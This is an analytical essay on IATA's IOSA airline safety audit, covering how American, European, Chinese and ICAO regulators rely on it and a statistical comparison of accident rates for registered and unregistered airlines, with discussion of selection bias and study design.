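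### Airlines outside IATA

According to Mills, 84 of the 308 airlines on the Registry in April 2009 were non-members, as were 150 of 388 a few years later. Mills takes this as a sign that certification has considerable value. Non-members probably seek it mainly to do business with partners, and some regional airline associations also require the audit.

But not all of these airlines had a free choice. By June 2006, Chile and Egypt had decided to require their own airlines to take the audit, whether or not they belonged to IATA (IATA, 2006). Others may have taken it because they were preparing to join IATA, which requires applicants to pass first. Some of these have presumably since become members, which could help explain why non-members are now only about a fifth of the Registry.

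Commercial pressure also has little effect on an airline that sells only its own flights. When IATA announced the membership rule, Flight International noted that the low-cost airlines with scheduled flights had all chosen to stay outside the association, so they faced no direct pressure to take the audit. Those airlines had good safety records at the time, but a badly run airline with no partners and no interest in joining IATA could also stay out, and only its government could make it take the audit.

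## How regulators use the audit

Some governments require their airlines to take the audit. In April 2009 IATA named nine countries that had written it into national law: Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Egypt, Madagascar, Mexico, Panama, Syria and Turkey. Most governments that use the audit give it less weight. They accept it as proof when an airline applies for one particular approval, consider it when they plan inspections, or have merely signed a document acknowledging its benefits. IATA often counts all these uses together, so its totals show how many governments have some connection with the audit but not how much any of them relies on it.

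### Countries that require the audit

IATA did not identify the nine laws or describe their terms, so it is unclear how much authority they give the audit. If a country makes registration a condition of an air operator certificate, IATA's auditors in effect help decide who may fly there. If it requires an audit but sets no penalty for a bad result, the airline only has to pay for the audit. At the 2010 symposium, according to Rosenkrans, Jim Anderson of IATA said that some states required the audit of all their airlines and others used it when they approved operator certificates. Anderson also said that the audit "was never meant to be 'pseudo-regulatory'" and that its standards were voluntary, though an airline has little choice about meeting them if its government requires it to.

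It is unclear how many of the nine requirements are still in force. In 2023 IATA counted 14 countries that include the audit in their regulations, but it didn't name them, and a country could "include" the audit just by letting airlines use it to check a partner. IATA's June 2026 fact sheet gives the United States, the EU and China as examples of regulators that use the audit, but mentions no national requirement. Of the nine countries, it mentions only Egypt and Costa Rica, and only because they have signed memorandums with IATA. Some of the requirements may well still be in force, since IATA doesn't present its examples as a complete list.

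Egypt and Madagascar were the only African countries among the nine. The African countries with memorandums in 2026 were Egypt, Mozambique, Nigeria and Rwanda. IATA says the memorandums acknowledge the audit's benefits, which is a much weaker commitment than a law.

Requiring the audit by law appeals to an authority with few inspectors because the airline pays for it. ALTA, the Latin American and Caribbean airline association, puts the price of a first audit at around $75,000 plus the auditors' travel. The country gets a fairly thorough examination of each airline every two years, including airlines that have no partners asking for one. But an authority that never reads the reports learns only that its airlines passed. ALTA says the audit is no substitute for state oversight and suggests that authorities use the reports to assess risks and plan their own inspections.

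### Proof for an American code-share

The best-documented official use of the audit is narrower and concerns foreign airlines. In February 2000 the US Department of Transportation and the FAA issued guidelines on how American airlines should check the safety of their foreign code-share partners. The FAA's *Code-Share Safety Program* (2001) then made one office responsible for the scheme. In July 2004 the FAA (2004) announced that it had reviewed IATA's standards and found them "comparable to and consistent with" its own. An American airline could then submit a partner's IOSA audit instead of sending its own team.

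The FAA's *Codeshare Safety Program Guidelines* (2015) contain the later version of the rules, and the FAA's *Foreign Operator Lists* page still refers to them. Suppose the American airline in Chicago wants to put its flight number on the partner's flights in Asia. The partner's home country must first be in Category 1. The American airline needs an audit programme that the FAA has accepted, and to use IOSA it must identify which parts of the audit cover the relevant ICAO standards. It then obtains the partner's report and makes sure the partner has corrected every fault that concerns an ICAO standard. Its director of safety signs a statement that the partner meets those standards, based on an on-site audit no more than 24 months old.

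FAA staff review the report, compare it with whatever else they know about the partner, and advise the Department of Transportation, which decides whether the code-share is in the public interest. While the arrangement lasts, the American airline must monitor the partner's accident record, finances, management turnover and equipment, among other things.

Using IOSA saves the American airline a trip to Asia but saves the FAA very little, because the guidelines leave the audit of the partner to the American airline in either case, and IOSA replaces one private audit with another. The government first checks the partner's home authority, and a good audit of the partner cannot make up for a failure there. Bangladesh was in Category 2 in 2025, so an airline from there could not carry an American airline's flight number on its own flights even if it was on the Registry. If the FAA downgrades a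 country to Category 2, the Department of Transportation expects American airlines to remove their codes from flights by that country's airlines immediately.

Being on the Registry isn't quite enough, even for an airline from a Category 1 country. IATA sometimes lets an airline stay registered with a temporary fix, but the American airline's director of safety isn't allowed to sign based on corrections the partner has only planned.

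The guidelines recommend that audit firms have no direct or indirect financial dealings with the foreign airline they examine. This is hard to reconcile with IOSA, because the audited airline pays IATA for the audit and, if it is a member, also pays dues. The FAA evidently doesn't think this disqualifies IOSA, but the guidelines don't explain why. Even the American authorities confuse IATA with ICAO, since the guidelines expand "ISARPs" as "ICAO Standards and Recommended Practices".

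GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 2005 report, counted 270 authorisations of code-shares with foreign airlines in fiscal years 2000 to 2004. The FAA objected to none of them on safety grounds, and the Department of Transportation suspended none because of known safety concerns. The FAA told GAO that it sometimes put a review on hold, and that airlines occasionally dropped a plan because they expected an objection. The lack of objections could mean that the review deterred bad applications or that it was lenient. Nearly all of these cases came before the FAA accepted IOSA, so they are weak evidence of how it treats IOSA reports.

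Accepting IOSA probably improved the records available to the FAA. The airlines' own audits had often failed to show that a partner had corrected its faults. GAO noted that airlines were starting to adopt a new audit programme, presumably IOSA, that required both the faults and the corrections to be documented.

### Code-shares in Europe and China

The EU also requires its airlines to audit foreign code-share partners, at the start and afterwards. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *FAQ n.19539*, last updated in 2023, the airline may do this itself or use a third party, and industry standards such as IOSA are one option. National authorities approve the arrangements. Under EASA's guidance for those authorities, *Consolidated AMC & GM to Annex II (Part-ARO)* (2019), they should check the airline's documents and audit programme, obtain a declaration from the airline, and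 verify that any outside auditor meets EASA's criteria.

The United Kingdom has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. *AMC2 ORO.AOC.115(b) Code-share agreements*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), leaves a British airline responsible for its partner's compliance even if someone else does the audit. The airline should also give the CAA the full audit report on request.

As in the United States, the audit saves work for airlines more than for the state. But if a code-share partner never flies to the EU, and so needs no authorisation from EASA, an IOSA audit may be the closest check it gets under the EU's code-share rules.

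According to IATA, China's aviation authority has included IOSA in an advisory circular on safety audits of foreign code-share partners. That sounds like the American arrangement, though IATA doesn't specify whether Chinese airlines must use IOSA or may choose to. The circular is better evidence of official use than China's memorandums with IATA. One signed in 2006 covered the exchange of information and experience in eleven areas, including safety and fuel efficiency.

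### A bonus for airlines that fly to Europe

A foreign airline that wants to operate its own flights to the EU faces a more direct check. The regulation on these airlines, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires EASA to assess whether each applicant complies. In its 2016 *FAQ n.19583*, EASA says that a place on the Registry may earn an airline "a certain bonus rating" when EASA decides how much risk the airline presents. This applies only if the industry standard covers the relevant requirements and EASA has no safety concerns about the airline. EASA adds that the audit does not replace its own assessment.

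The bonus probably affects how closely EASA examines an airline. In answers updated in January 2026, EASA says it can take further steps when the risk justifies them, including technical meetings with the airline and an on-site audit. An airline with a bonus is presumably less likely to face these. If so, the industry audit does reduce the state's work at some airlines, although EASA still decides when to take further steps and can spend the time it saves on airlines that worry it more. EASA has not disclosed how many points the bonus is worth or how often it has spared an airline a visit.

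### Fewer inspections at home

EASA guidance allows a national authority to adapt its inspections of one of its own airlines if the airline has shown it complies with industry standards, so that the authority does not repeat "specific audit items". The guidance refers to industry standards in general, but IATA cites the risk-based oversight cycles of EU authorities as one of the official uses of IOSA. Although the guidance gives airlines no rights, in practice it may reduce state oversight more than any of the code-share rules.

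For example, an authority may have planned to spend an afternoon checking an airline's records to see whether its new pilots completed their training. If IOSA auditors checked the same records six months earlier and the authority has their report, it can skip that check. EASA's guidance does not require the authority to spend that afternoon on other inspections.

EASA sets conditions for using industry audits this way. The auditors must be independent and systematic. The audits must be relevant to EU rules, easy to match with the authority's own checks, and frequent enough to fit its schedule. The authority needs access to the results, and should have verified that an accreditation scheme and an accreditation body exist. EASA also warns authorities against considering industry standards in isolation from other evidence about an airline's risk.

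Two of these conditions have become harder to apply since EASA published the 2019 text. IATA then accredited separate audit organisations, but it now carries out the audits itself, so an authority has to decide what counts as accreditation. Risk-based audits also no longer cover every standard at each renewal, so an authority that gives an airline credit for an item needs to check that the latest audit covered it. The Registry doesn't provide this information.

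Under EASA's minimum requirements, an authority should cover all aspects of an airline's operation within each planning cycle and carry out at least one audit on site. The length of the cycle depends on the airline's risks and how well it manages them, so a place on the Registry does not entitle an airline to a longer one. Inspectors may also visit unannounced, whereas IOSA auditors arrange their visits months ahead.

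British Airways originally refused the audit because its regulator would not inspect it any less in return. Under the CAA's current guidance, *AMC1 ARO.GEN.305(b);(d);(d1) Oversight programme*, the regulator should consider industry standards when planning an airline's oversight. This gives the airline some of what it wanted in the written guidance, but does not show whether British inspectors actually come less often. Finding out would require comparing an authority's inspection hours at registered and unregistered airlines, before and after it began to give credit for the audit. EASA does not ask authorities in its guidance to publish such figures.

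### ICAO's recognition and the memorandums

ICAO has endorsed the audit without requiring it. When the heads of the world's aviation authorities met in Montreal in March 2006, their *Conclusions and Recommendations* (ICAO, 2006) noted IOSA "with interest" and described the data from such schemes as potentially very useful to states in their oversight. They also admitted that some states could not oversee their airlines properly, and might never have the staff, money and volume of flying to do so alone. They proposed that states pool their resources through regional organisations, and did not suggest that industry audits could do the job.

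In the record of a meeting, ICAO (2006) called IOSA complementary to its own audits of states. IOSA examines airlines, while ICAO's audits examine authorities. Shortly before the meeting, ICAO and IATA had signed a memorandum on sharing information from the two programmes. An article from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation (2006) welcomed this but argued that individual authorities also had to improve their oversight.

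In 2025 IATA told ICAO's Assembly that the Global Aviation Safety Plan, ICAO's plan for reducing accidents, recognises IOSA. The plan's 2020–2022 edition lists six industry programmes, two of them IATA's, and sets a target of getting more airlines and other aviation companies to take part in such programmes. ICAO's manual for inspectors mentions IOSA as a source of information for authorities reviewing aircraft leases, code-shares and foreign airlines.

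None of this obliges a state to do anything. A state has to notify ICAO if it departs from an ICAO standard, but not if it ignores a programme listed in the safety plan. The participation target also concerns how many companies take part, so a state could help to meet it even if its inspectors never open a report.

IATA's memorandums with individual authorities are similar. There were about 27 in 2023 and 31 in June 2026. The countries covered include Germany, Australia and Singapore, which have large aviation industries, as well as Moldova, Lebanon and Iran. The United States is not among them, although its code-share rules rely on the audit more explicitly than a memorandum acknowledging the audit's benefits would. Only eight of the 27 EU members are covered, although EASA's guidance applies to all of them. The number of memorandums is therefore a poor measure of how much governments use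 the audit.

### What regulators check in return

Of the regulators, the FAA has described the closest supervision of IATA. Besides assessing code-share audits and auditing IATA, it sat on every committee with IATA in 2010, according to John Barbagallo, who managed the agency's international programmes. Rosenkrans reports Barbagallo as saying that the FAA audited IATA to make sure it was "up to date on the latest processes". That is useful, but it is different from sending FAA inspectors back to an airline to look for faults the auditors missed. A reviewer who reads an audit report can notice that the airline has not corrected a fault, but cannot notice a fault that the auditors never found.

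The FAA's 2015 guidelines still provided for a review of each code-share report but do not mention audits of IATA, so it isn't clear whether the FAA has continued them. In Europe the equivalent task falls to each national authority, which has to satisfy itself about the auditors before it gives credit for their work. In principle, 27 authorities could each examine IATA separately, or each could assume that another has done it.

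Regulators can often see the full audit report but don't necessarily receive a copy. The audited airline owns the report, so United Airlines sent the FAA only a signed statement that a partner airline had passed. FAA staff can arrange with the American airline to read the full report, in person or electronically. Audits of American airlines were less closely tied to FAA oversight. Airline representatives said in 2010 that regulators typically did not ask for these reports, and the FAA gave the inspectors responsible for American airlines no guidance on using them.

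More audit information has become available since then. In 2010 IATA, ICAO, the US Department of Transportation and the European Commission agreed to share audit information that did not identify individual airlines. Regulators can use this to find a common weakness, such as poor training records across a region, but not to decide which airline to inspect. IATA has also built an online platform, IATA Connect, for exchanging reports. In 2025 IATA expected authorities to join later, and its 2026 fact sheet lists regulators as users, but airlines still control what they share there.

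### Why many governments do not use it

According to IATA, Nick Careen, its executive responsible for safety, told a conference in 2023 that more than 40 governments used the audit in their oversight or intended to, while "many more do not". Even counting those that only intended to use it, that was little more than a fifth of ICAO's 193 member states. Careen did not explain why the others did not use it.

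EASA has given the clearest reason for limiting the audit's role. An airline has to demonstrate compliance with ICAO standards to the regulator, and an industry certificate does not do that. EASA's conditions for giving credit suggest practical reasons too. The authority may not be able to get the report, or the audit may be less strict than national rules, and inspectors would then still have to check the difference.

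The authorities that most need help find these conditions hardest to meet. Someone has to read the report, compare it with national law, judge whether the corrections are adequate and decide what to inspect instead. An authority with many experienced inspectors can do this but needs the audit less, while one with three inspectors may find it easier to require registration and leave the reports unread.

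IATA consistently describes the audit as complementing state oversight. It also told the ICAO Assembly in 2025 that using industry programmes could "avoid cost increases in state safety oversight programs" by directing scarce resources where they matter most. An authority short of inspectors could easily take that as a reason not to hire more.

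## Accident rates of audited and unaudited airlines

In 2025, airlines on the Registry had 0.98 accidents per million sectors, compared with 2.55 for airlines off it, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). Registered airlines have had the lower rate in every year since 2005. The gap is too persistent to be due to chance, but much of it probably comes from differences between the airlines rather than from the audit. Between 2019 and 2023, there was no gap in Europe and North America. Registered airlines outside IATA have had about twice the accident rate of IATA's members, although both groups pass the same audit.

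### What IATA counts as an accident

IATA's accident counts cover commercial flights by jets and turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) that weigh at least 5,700 kilograms. They exclude business jets, military flights and test flights. An event counts if someone had boarded intending to fly and the event killed someone or caused major structural damage. Damage qualifies if the repair costs more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower, or if the aircraft is beyond economic repair (a hull loss). IATA's accident task force can add other events it considers relevant.

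A tail strike, in which the aircraft's tail scrapes the runway, therefore counts as one accident if the repair is expensive enough, the same as a crash that kills everyone on board. Nine of the 51 accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, none of them fatal. Eight other accidents caused deaths, including 394 on board.

The $1 million limit has not risen with inflation since 2005, and IATA says its count therefore now includes less severe accidents than it once did. The limit is only 2 per cent of the value of a $50 million jet, so an airline with a new fleet can have accidents counted for damage that is minor for the aircraft.

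IATA is probably also less likely to learn of minor accidents at small airlines in poor countries. For accidents between 2019 and 2023, states completed 78 per cent of the investigation reports in North America but 19 per cent in Africa. If IATA's count misses more accidents at airlines off the Registry than at airlines on it, the published gap between their accident rates is too small.

### The comparison by year

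The table compares the accident rates of audited and unaudited airlines for each year, per million sectors. The last column gives the rates IATA first published for four of these years, though it has revised its figures for others as well. The rows up to 2023 come from the data behind IATA's *2024 Full Year Accident Update* (2025), and the last two from the following year's edition.

| Year | Accidents on / off Registry | Rate on | Rate off | Ratio | First published (on / off) |
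|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 33 / 33 | 1.29 | 2.69 | 2.1 | 1.14 / 3.23 |
| 2016 | 36 / 28 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 1.7 | |
| 2017 | 20 / 25 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 2.7 | |
| 2018 | 36 / 30 | 1.13 | 2.20 | 1.9 | |
| 2019 | 31 / 23 | 0.95 | 1.63 | 1.7 | |
| 2020 | 19 / 15 | 1.12 | 2.77 | 2.5 | |
| 2021 | 14 / 16 | 0.72 | 2.85 | 4.0 | 0.45 / 2.86 |
| 2022 | 19 / 24 | 0.78 | 3.10 | 4.0 | 0.70 / 2.82 |
| 2023 | 27 / 15 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.5 | |
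| 2024 | 31 / 23 | 1.09 | about 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.92 / 1.70 |
| 2025 | 30 / 21 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 | |

The accident rate of unregistered airlines varies between 1.5 and 4.0 times that of registered airlines, without a clear trend. AeroSafety World (2011) reports that in 2010 IATA put the accident rate of registered airlines 53 per cent below that of the others, a ratio of about 2.1.

A single year has too few accidents to measure the gap precisely. In 2025, airlines on the Registry had 30 accidents and airlines off it had 21, and the accident rate off the Registry was 2.6 times the rate on it (2.55 / 0.98). If accidents happen independently of one another, the standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is √(1/30 + 1/21), or about 0.28. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which means dividing and multiplying 2.6 by about 1.75, and this gives a range from 1.5 to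 4.5.

Ten years of data give a much narrower range. According to the 2024 edition, registered airlines had 262 accidents in 265 million sectors from 2015 to 2024, and the others had 228 in 106 million. The rates are 0.99 and 2.14 accidents per million sectors, a ratio of 2.2, with an interval from 1.8 to 2.6.

### How 2024 got worse a year later

IATA first reported 46 accidents in 40.6 million sectors for 2024, a rate of 1.13 per million. A year later it put the 2024 figures at 54 accidents in 37.9 million sectors, a rate of 1.42. It attributes such changes to a revised definition of an accident and to better information about accidents and flights. Most of its flight data come from OAG, a company that compiles airline schedules.

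The eight extra accidents account for about two-thirds of the increase in the rate, and the drop of 2.7 million in estimated sectors accounts for the rest. Registered and unregistered airlines each had four of the extra accidents, but IATA's rounded rates imply that estimated sectors fell by about 3 per cent for registered airlines and about 15 per cent for unregistered ones. Together, these changes raised the unregistered airlines' accident rate from 1.70 to about 2.4, and its ratio to the registered airlines' rate from 1.8 to 2.2.

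It makes sense to apply a new definition to old years, since otherwise the rates would not be comparable. But the revision meant that IATA could report an improvement in the overall accident rate for 2025, from 1.42 to 1.32, when the rate would have risen from the original figure of 1.13. The count for 2023 changed even more, from 30 accidents in an older table in the 2024 edition's data to 42 in the final one.

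The revisions do not change the basic finding, since registered airlines have lower accident rates in every version. But a change of a few tenths from one year to the next deserves little attention, particularly for unregistered airlines, because nobody seems to know very precisely how many flights they operate.

### Fatal accidents and hull losses

The gap is wider for serious accidents. From 2015 to 2024, registered airlines had 39 hull losses and other airlines had 75, although the others flew less than half as much. The rate was 0.15 hull losses per million sectors for registered airlines and 0.71 for the others, almost five times as high.

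Hull losses are an imperfect measure of danger, because the owner of an old turboprop may scrap it after damage that the owner of a new jet would repair. The Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World, noted in 2011 that the Foundation regards hull losses as more of an economic measure than a safety one. IATA replaced its hull-loss rates in 2025 for much the same reason.

Data on deaths do not have this problem. IATA's measure of "fatality risk" adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident, then divides the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, whether the aircraft carried 20 people or 200, and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. From 2015 to 2024, these shares added up to about 13 for registered airlines and 26 for the others. Fatality risk was 0.05 per million flights for registered airlines and 0.25 for the others,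 again a ratio of about five.

These totals are small, so a single year is weak evidence and can point either way. All 121 people who died on board in 2021 were on unregistered airlines. In a foreword to IATA's *2021 Safety Report* (2022), the chair of its accident task force wrote that this "highlights the important role that IOSA has on safety performance". In 2024, all 244 people who died on board were on registered airlines, and the fatality risk off the Registry was zero. By the same reasoning, those figures would show that the audit makes flying more dangerous. In 2025 the risk off the Registry rose to 0.45, while IATA's figures imply about 0.1 on it.

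### Registered airlines outside IATA

In January 2026 nearly a quarter of registered airlines did not belong to IATA. IATA publishes no separate accident rate for them, but one can be calculated.

In 2025, registered airlines had 30 accidents, or 0.98 per million sectors, and IATA members had 21, or 0.72 per million. These figures imply that registered airlines flew about 30.6 million sectors and members about 29.2 million. If all members are registered, the registered airlines outside IATA had the other nine accidents in about 1.4 million sectors, a rate of roughly six per million. Unregistered airlines, which had never passed the audit or had dropped out, had a much lower rate of 2.55 per million.

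Rounding the rates could distort the result because the calculation subtracts one large number from another. Using IATA's rates for airlines outside IATA (3.09) and off the Registry (2.55) instead gives 1.47 million sectors and a rate of 6.1, so rounding does not explain the result.

The assumption that all members are registered is less certain. IATA says it has more than 370 members, but it counted only about 344 of them on the Registry in January 2026. It explains that all members "capable of being IOSA-audited" are registered. If the unregistered members flew 2 per cent of all members' flights and had no accidents, the rate for registered non-members would fall from about six to 4.4, still a high rate.

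The biggest weakness is that nine accidents in one year are very few. The same calculation for earlier years, where IATA's data contain exact numbers of sectors, gives a different picture:

| Period | IATA members | Registered non-members | Unregistered airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 1.15 | 2.74 | 3.76 |
| 2015–2019 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 2.11 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.81 | 1.96 | 2.21 |
| 2025 | 0.72 | about 6 | 2.55 |

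Registered non-members had a lower accident rate than unregistered airlines in every year from 2011 to 2024. Over the whole period, registered non-members had 136 accidents in 68 million sectors, or 2.0 per million sectors, compared with 2.6 for unregistered airlines and 0.95 for members.

The year 2025 is therefore the exception. At a rate of 2.0, registered non-members would have had about three accidents that year. They had nine, which would rarely happen by chance alone. But they had only one in 2023 and one in 2024, and the rate for the three years together is about 2.5, close to that of unregistered airlines. The group has also shrunk from 7.5 million sectors in 2019 to about 1.5 million, presumably because some of its larger airlines joined IATA. The 2025 rate alone doesn't show that the audit does nothing for airlines outside the association.

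The longer record is more informative. Members have had less than half the accident rate of registered non-members, although both groups face the same standards and, since IATA took over the audits, the same pool of auditors. Something about the airlines other than the audit must explain that difference. The audit might explain the difference between registered non-members and unregistered airlines, but that difference is much smaller, with a ratio of accident rates of 1.3 (interval 1.1 to 1.6).

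### Who joins and who leaves

Even an audit that improved no airline would produce a gap in accident rates if safer airlines were more likely to join the Registry and stay on it. A well-run airline can pass the audit cheaply and is more likely to have partners that ask for it, while a badly run one may give up after a preparatory visit. An airline may also lose its registration after a ban or a suspended operator certificate, and any later accidents then count toward the unregistered group's rate.

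IATA's historical data show the effect of sorting in the scheme's early years. In 2005 and 2006, when most airlines on the Registry were early joiners, the Registry's accident rate was 1.5 per million sectors. In 2009 and 2010, after the membership deadlines had brought in later joiners, it was 2.2. The rate for airlines off the Registry also rose, from 4.3 to 4.6, but the rate for all airlines fell from 3.3 to 3.0.

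Those figures are what one would expect if the airlines that joined the Registry had higher accident rates than those already on it but lower rates than those that stayed off. Their move would raise both groups' averages without any flight becoming more dangerous. Similarly, if an airline that is worse than the average registered airline but better than the average unregistered one leaves the Registry, both groups appear safer.

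The Registry has some value even if the audit only identifies safer airlines without improving them. An American airline looking for a safe partner in Asia wants to know which airlines are safer, and it matters little to the passengers whether the audit made them so. But a list of airlines that were already safe doesn't show whether making more airlines take the audit would prevent accidents.

### Aircraft and regions

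Turboprops also made up a larger share of unregistered airlines' flights, at about 28 per cent from 2015 to 2024, compared with 8 per cent for registered airlines. IATA overstates the difference when it says that unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops. Turboprops had about three times the accident rate of jets, but the aircraft itself may not be the cause, because turboprops often serve short runways and remote towns.

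Comparing jets and turboprops separately reduces the gap. For jets, the rate was 0.91 for registered airlines and 1.43 for unregistered ones, a ratio of 1.6. For turboprops, the rates were 1.9 and 3.9, a ratio of 2.1. If unregistered airlines had matched the registered airlines' rate for each type of aircraft, they would have had about 127 accidents over the ten years. They had 228, or 1.8 times as many, compared with a ratio of 2.2 before the adjustment. The mix of aircraft therefore explains some of the gap but not most of it.

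The differences between regions are more striking. IATA's data for 2019 to 2023, from before its latest revisions, break down as follows:

| Region of the airline | Rate on Registry | Rate off Registry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Asia-Pacific, North Asia, Middle East and North Africa | 0.48 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and some of its neighbours) | 1.40 | 7.43 | 5.3 |

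In Europe and North America, unregistered airlines were about as safe as registered ones. The comparison is based on 78 accidents, enough to make a gap as large as the worldwide one unlikely. Governments in these regions generally supervise airlines well, so even unregistered airlines have competent inspectors watching them. British Airways' early complaint that the audit offered no value for money therefore looks reasonable, at least on safety.

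In Africa, Latin America and the former Soviet states the gap is very large, and the lower bound of the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is 3.2. One possible explanation is that the audit improves safety most where state oversight is weakest. Another is that airlines within these regions differ more from one another than airlines elsewhere do. A national airline with new jets and foreign partners may share a country with a small operator flying forty-year-old turboprops to gravel runways, and only the first is likely to be on the Registry. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the regional figures are not enough to tell how much each contributes.

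Adjusting for region lowers the worldwide ratio from 2.5 to 2.1 but does not remove the gap. If unregistered airlines had matched the registered rate in each of IATA's eight regions, they would have had 42 accidents in those five years instead of 89. IATA does not publish enough data to adjust for region and aircraft type at the same time, or for anything finer, such as country or fleet age.

### How much the country matters

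Regions are a crude way to group airlines, since Africa includes both Ethiopia and countries without a functioning aviation authority. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has instead compared countries grouped by level of development. He measures the risk that a passenger on a randomly chosen scheduled flight will die in an accident, weighting each crash by the proportion of passengers killed.

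*Airline passengers in developing countries face 13 times crash risk as US* (2010) reports that the risk from 2000 to 2007 was 1 in 14 million in the richest countries, 1 in 2 million in a middle group that included Brazil, India and Taiwan, and 1 in 800,000 in the rest. The differences between the three groups were far too large to be due to chance.

The middle group then improved quickly. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) put its risk for 2008 to 2012 at 1 in 6.6 million. This was three times the risk in the richest countries, down from seven times, and the difference had become small enough that it could be due to chance. In the least developed countries the risk was 1 in 600,000, no better than before and eleven times that of the middle group.

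The least developed countries therefore had about 33 times the risk of the richest ones. With differences that large, a small difference in where airlines fly can produce a gap like IATA's. In an invented example, the audit has no effect and every airline comes from either the richest countries or the least developed. If the least developed countries account for 2 per cent of registered airlines' flights and 10 per cent of the others', the unregistered airlines will have 2.6 times the risk, the same as the 2025 ratio for accidents. The comparison is rough because Barnett measures deaths rather than all accidents.

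Barnett's categories do not show why flying is riskier in poorer countries. Weak state oversight is an obvious possible cause. AeroSafety World reports that IATA's analysts named deficient regulatory oversight as the most common underlying weakness in runway excursions in 2010, though there were only 20 such accidents. Countries also differ in money, airports, navigation equipment and weather forecasts, and those short of one are often short of the others.

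*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) examined several of these factors together, using data on airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. Airlines based in countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better aviation infrastructure had fewer accidents. So did airlines whose chief executives had been in the job longer. Airlines whose directors were less qualified, held more outside posts or changed more often had more accidents, even after the analysis controlled for the airline's finances.

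These are also correlations, and a good board may be a sign of a good airline rather than the reason for it. But the results suggest that two airlines in the same country, with the same aircraft, may differ in ways that affect both their safety and their chance of passing an audit. A comparison that adjusted only for country and fleet would attribute the effects of earlier good management to the audit. Financial health could bias the comparison in a similar way. Some of the earlier studies that Khadivar and colleagues review found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents, while others found no relationship.

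### The case that the audit prevents accidents

None of this shows that the audit has no effect, and IATA can make a reasonable case that it has a substantial one.

Airlines had corrected more than 5,000 Findings from the audits by early 2006. Many of the audit standards cover areas where failings can cause accidents, such as pilot training and maintenance. Thousands of corrections to training records, procedures and maintenance programmes probably prevented some accidents, especially at airlines that no competent inspector had visited for years.

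Registered airlines have had a lower overall accident rate than unregistered airlines every year, and a lower rate for jets in twelve of the fourteen years from 2011 to 2024. The gap is largest for fatal accidents and in the regions where an outside audit should add most. If registered airlines simply had better public relations or accident counts that favored them, one would expect the gap to be smaller for fatal crashes, which nobody can hide.

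The record of registered airlines outside IATA also supports this argument. These airlines have no membership to protect, and many are presumably smaller and poorer than the members, yet they had fewer accidents per flight than unregistered airlines in each of fourteen consecutive years. Over the whole period, their rate was about a quarter lower. If the two groups were otherwise similar, that difference would be a fair estimate of the audit's effect, and a good return on an audit that costs well under $100,000.

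IATA could also object that the adjustments may remove some of the audit's own effect. Suppose an airline replaces its head of training and retires its oldest aircraft to pass the audit. A study that then compares it only with airlines that have equally good training and equally new aircraft will find no benefit from the audit, because those improvements are how the audit made the airline safer.

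Unregistered airlines may also benefit from the scheme. IATA has offered the standards for free since 2005, so an airline can use them without booking an audit. A regulator that relies on the audit for its better airlines may send more inspectors to the others. If either happens often, unregistered airlines are safer than they would be without the scheme, and the gap in accident rates understates the scheme's effect.

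In Barnett's results, risk in the middle group of countries fell by a factor of 3.3 between 2000–2007 and 2008–2012, as IATA was making the audit compulsory for its members. The least developed countries, where fewer airlines could pass, did not improve. However, Barnett does not consider the audit as a cause, and notes that the middle group had begun to catch up before 2000. The same years also brought the EU's list of banned airlines, more ICAO audits of states and rapid economic growth in China and India.

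IATA is usually careful about this. In the summary of its 2021 report, it accurately describes a "strong correlation" between registration and safety. In the foreword, however, it infers more from a single year of fatal accidents than the data allow.

### Before and after the deadlines

A better approach is to follow airlines over time and see whether their safety improved after they took the audit. IATA's historical data allow a rough version of this. IATA members had until the end of 2008 to register, while most other airlines faced no such deadline, so one can compare how the two groups' accident rates changed from before the deadline to after it.

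| | 2005–2006 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| IATA members | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Airlines outside IATA | 4.74 | 4.38 |

The members' rate hardly changed, while the rate for airlines outside IATA fell by about 8 per cent. On its face, this is a disappointing result for the audit. The members' average should have fallen anyway when the 21 airlines that missed the deadlines left.

But this comparison can't settle much, because members had only 39 accidents in the first period and 44 in the second. Allowing for chance, the figures are consistent with the audit cutting members' accidents by a third, or with those accidents rising by three-quarters relative to other airlines'. Any effect is also harder to see because many members had passed the audit before 2006 and some airlines outside IATA passed during the period.

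Over a longer period, the accident rates of IATA members and non-members have fallen at a similar pace. Between 2005–2006 and 2020–2024, the rate fell by 44 per cent among members and by 54 per cent among non-members. The two groups are no longer made up of the same airlines, because some of the larger non-members have joined IATA. Still, the figures show no sign that the audit made members improve faster.

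### What a proper test would look like

The deadlines of 2006 to 2008 would allow a much better study, using individual airlines instead of averages. A researcher would start with every airline that belonged to IATA in December 2005, when the board set a penalty for missing the deadlines, and find the date each first passed the audit. The study would then compare each airline's record before and after that date with the records of airlines that had already passed or had not yet passed. Comparing each airline with its own past would remove the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as their home country.

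The study would have to keep airlines that left IATA. Dropping them would repeat the problem with the Registry, since the airlines that failed probably have the worst records. The study would also need to account for other changes at about the same time, such as new aircraft, an ICAO audit of the home state, a different FAA rating or a European ban.

The timing of audits would still not be random. All members faced the same deadlines, and those that waited until the last month were probably weaker or poorer. Some may have delayed because they were already fixing serious problems, which would make the audit look more effective than it was. The researcher could check for this by testing whether airlines began to improve well before they signed a contract for the audit. Some improvement shortly before the audit is to be expected, because preparing for it is part of the treatment.

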